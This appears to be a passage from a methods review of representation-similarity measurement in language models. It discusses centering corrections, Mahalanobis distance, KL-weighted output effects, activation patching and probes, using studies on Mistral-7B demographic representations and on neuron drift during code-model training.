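A correction can improve an overall score while making the relevant comparison worse. Robbani studied whether demographic groups are arranged in Mistral-7B's hidden states according to their real opinions. Each of the 169 groups combined two traits, such as age and party, or race and religion. For every pair of groups, Robbani compared the cosine distance between their hidden states with the difference between their answers in Pew Research Center surveys.

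The hidden states had a large shared mean. Its norm was 0.95 times their average norm, which implies a baseline cosine of about $0.95^2$, or 0.90. Centering on the mean of all 169 groups raised the overall correlation with the survey from 0.185 to 0.301, an increase of 63%. But the correlation fell within each of the three types of group that Robbani checked:

| Pairs compared at layer 17 | Uncentered | Centered |
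|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.185 | 0.301 |
| Age and party | 0.455 | 0.375 |
| Education and income | 0.490 | 0.454 |
| Race and religion | 0.072 | 0.033 |

The overall figure combines comparisons within and between types. Prompts for different types name different traits, so some of the distance between an age group and a religious group comes from the wording. Robbani concludes that centering mainly aligned the scales of the different types and uses uncentered distances for the rest of the study.

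The lower correlations within types may have a geometric cause. When the content components $u_1$ and $u_2$ are short compared with the mean vector μ and orthogonal to it, the uncentered cosine distance is approximately

$$1-\cos(h_1,h_2)\approx\frac{\|u_1-u_2\|^2}{2\|\mu\|^2}.$$

Uncentered cosine distance therefore ranks pairs by the Euclidean distance between their content components, which includes differences in length that centered cosine distance ignores. Suppose three groups have the content components $(1,0)$, $(3,0)$ and $(1,1)$. The uncentered distance between the first two is four times that between the first and third. After centering, the cosine distance is zero between the first two and 0.29 between the first and third.

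If a longer content component represents a stronger version of the same opinion, centered cosine makes moderate and extreme groups look identical, while the survey distance still separates them. Euclidean distances would test this explanation because they preserve differences in length and centering does not change them. The drops are small and come from one layer, so they justify checking corrections within each type but do not show that centering generally harms the measurement.

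Centering changed Kopteva's results much more. Kopteva encoded up to 250 posts from each age group with a small sentence encoder and averaged the vectors. These vectors come from the encoder, not from the hidden states of the agents that wrote the posts. The averages for consecutive age groups had a cosine of about 0.96. Subtracting the mean over both months lowered it to between 0.36 and 0.39, and subtracting each month's own mean lowered it to between 0.28 and 0.32.

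The uncentered value of 0.96 is weak evidence that the discussion continued from one sample to the next, because unrelated posts could produce it too. The two-month mean has a norm of 0.32. If the encoder gives every post a norm of 1, as its standard version does, two random posts have a cosine of about $0.32^2$, or 0.10. Averaging 250 unrelated posts into each vector would raise the cosine to about 0.97.

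The centered value is also easy to misread, because each sample contains different posts. Under the same assumptions, choosing 250 posts at random accounts for roughly half of the variance that remains after centering, so two independent samples from an unchanged discussion would have a centered cosine of only about 0.5. Kopteva interprets the low centered cosine as a fast loss of similarity over several hours, but drawing different posts from an unchanged discussion could produce much of that drop. Splitting the posts of one sample into random halves and comparing their averages would measure this effect directly.

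The choice of mean also affects similarity over longer periods. For samples three to four days apart, the centered cosine was about 0.19 with one mean for both months and between 0.07 and 0.09 with separate monthly means. Subtracting separate means removes any average difference between April and May, so it is useful for studying continuity within a month but not for testing whether the discussion changed between the months. Subtracting the two-month mean also removes subjects that the agents discussed throughout. A researcher could keep those subjects by taking the mean from ordinary texts outside Moltbook.

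Rescaling directions can reverse the order of two distances. Godoy Ortiz used Mahalanobis distance, which divides the difference along each principal component by that component's standard deviation. With it, literal translations were closest, but free rewordings of the same idea were further apart than sentences about different subjects. Suppose subject matter varies along a direction with a standard deviation of 10, and wording along one with a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling then reduces a difference of 20 in subject to 2 but leaves a difference of 3 in wording unchanged.

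Godoy Ortiz also removed the largest principal components and used cosine similarity. Over a range of layers, this gave the more intuitive order, with sentences about the same idea closest and sentences from different subject areas furthest apart. Both distances describe real structure, but only the cosine measure with those components removed suits a claim about similarity in meaning.

A correction should shrink the placebo distance and preserve a known change in the claimed property. One that only shrinks the placebo distance may be removing real change along with the artifact.

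### Checking against the model's behavior

A model's behavior can help researchers choose between corrected scores. Schiekiera and colleagues showed each model a noun with 16 other nouns and asked it to choose the two most closely related to the first. They repeated this until every noun had appeared with every other, then calculated how similar the nouns were from the model's choices. For words left out of the fitting, these similarities predicted hidden-state similarities better than standard word vectors or the average of other models did. A researcher could use the same test to compare centered and uncentered scores, but would need to choose the score on one set of words and test the claim on another.

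The result of this test depends on the behavioral task. Similarities based on free association, where the model names any five related words, agreed much less with the same hidden states. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to sparse data, because the answers for different nouns rarely overlap. Poor agreement with behavior can therefore come from the behavioral measure rather than the distance measure.

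This method tests whether the geometry is meaningful in general. Three other checks ask whether a particular change matters to the model:

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Distance weighted by the output matrix | a direct effect on the word scores | effects through later layers |
| Replacing a hidden state and measuring the predictions | an effect on the predictions for the tested prompts | effects on other prompts, and information with copies elsewhere |
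| Training a probe | information that a simple classifier can read | whether the model uses that information |

#### Weighting by the output matrix

*Beyond Scalars* argues that any change in $\|W_Uv\|$, its measure of the size of a displacement's direct effect on the word scores, reflects a genuine shift in the word probabilities. This claim is too strong even at the last layer, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a displacement that raised every score by 1 would give $\|W_Uv\|$ a value of 224 but leave the probabilities unchanged. Raising only one word's score by 3 would give a value of 3, but could raise that word's probability from 0.30 to 0.90.

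A better measure weights each word by its probability. If the displacement changes the score of word $i$ by $\delta_i$, then for small changes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions is approximately

$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\frac12\sum_i p_i(\delta_i-\bar\delta)^2,\qquad \bar\delta=\sum_i p_i\delta_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the original probability. This ignores a constant change in all the scores, and it gives little weight to words that the model would almost never produce. Like $\|W_Uv\|$, it still misses effects through later layers.

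#### Replacing a hidden state

To include the later layers, a researcher can run the model on two inputs, copy a hidden state from the first run into the same place in the second, and run the remaining layers. The KL divergence between the second run's predictions with and without the copied state measures the effect of the replacement.

The result needs an upper reference point, which the researcher can get by swapping the whole input. In Robbani's study, naming the correct demographic group in the prompt, rather than another group, brought the predicted survey answers only about 0.004 closer to that group's real answers, compared with a total error of about 0.37. Replacing the outputs of one to three attention heads had no visible effect, but the experiment could hardly have found one when changing the whole prompt had so little effect.

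Robbani then replaced the outputs of all 32 heads in one layer at the words naming the group. For groups defined by race and political ideology, this moved the predictions toward the new group 42% as far as swapping the whole identity did. Yet the model's arrangements of these groups were among the weakest matches to the survey. Groups defined by education and income matched it much better, but replacing the outputs in any single layer had no detectable effect for them. The fit between the distances and the survey was therefore a poor guide to which differences the model used, although the study had only six types of group and 12 pairs in each.

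Replacing a state may not have the expected effect even if the model uses the information, since other layers or tokens may hold copies. When the replacement does have the expected effect, the result can still mislead, because the combination of old and new states may never occur naturally. Robbani replaced the output of one head that represented the groups well. In all 12 pairs, predictions for groups defined by race and religion moved in the wrong direction more than under a random control.

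In the invented audit, the researcher would copy the question's hidden states from a run with an emotional conversation into a run with neutral text, then do the same between two neutral runs and compare the effects on the model's predictions. If the KL divergences were 0.020 and 0.019, the predictions would provide little evidence that the conversation mattered, even if the distance of 0.01 were statistically reliable.

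#### Training a probe

A probe that predicts a property from hidden states shows that they contain information about it, but that information may not distinguish the groups being compared. Robbani trained a probe on the output of a single attention head to predict each group's survey answers, and its predictions were 21% to 31% closer to the real answers than the model's own. But the average of other groups' answers to the same question was closer still, and the probe recovered almost nothing about how the groups ranked on each question. It had mainly learned how people in general answer each question, so its accuracy was weak evidence that the head distinguishes the groups.

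A probe's result depends on which condition's data it was trained on. If researchers train a separate probe for each condition, each probe can adapt to a representation that has moved, so accuracy may stay the same. Training a probe in one condition and testing it in the other can detect the movement, but accuracy can also fall because of a shift that all inputs share.

#### Internal change with stable behavior

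Stable behavior does not show that the representation stayed the same. After the first 4% of training in Wilam's study, the model stopped improving at predicting tokens that Python's grammar largely determines. A linear probe identified the language elements with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three checkpoints tested. But the neurons that responded most to each element kept changing until the end of training.

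Removing neurons showed that this change affected how the model worked. For the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it, removing the current neurons at the end of training raised the prediction loss by 0.40 nats more than removing a random set. Removing the neurons identified at 84 billion tokens, when performance had levelled off, raised it by only 0.14 nats more than a random set, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.42. The same function had therefore largely moved to other neurons. The behavioral checks support a claim that different neurons now carry the model's knowledge of Python, but not a claim that the knowledge itself changed.
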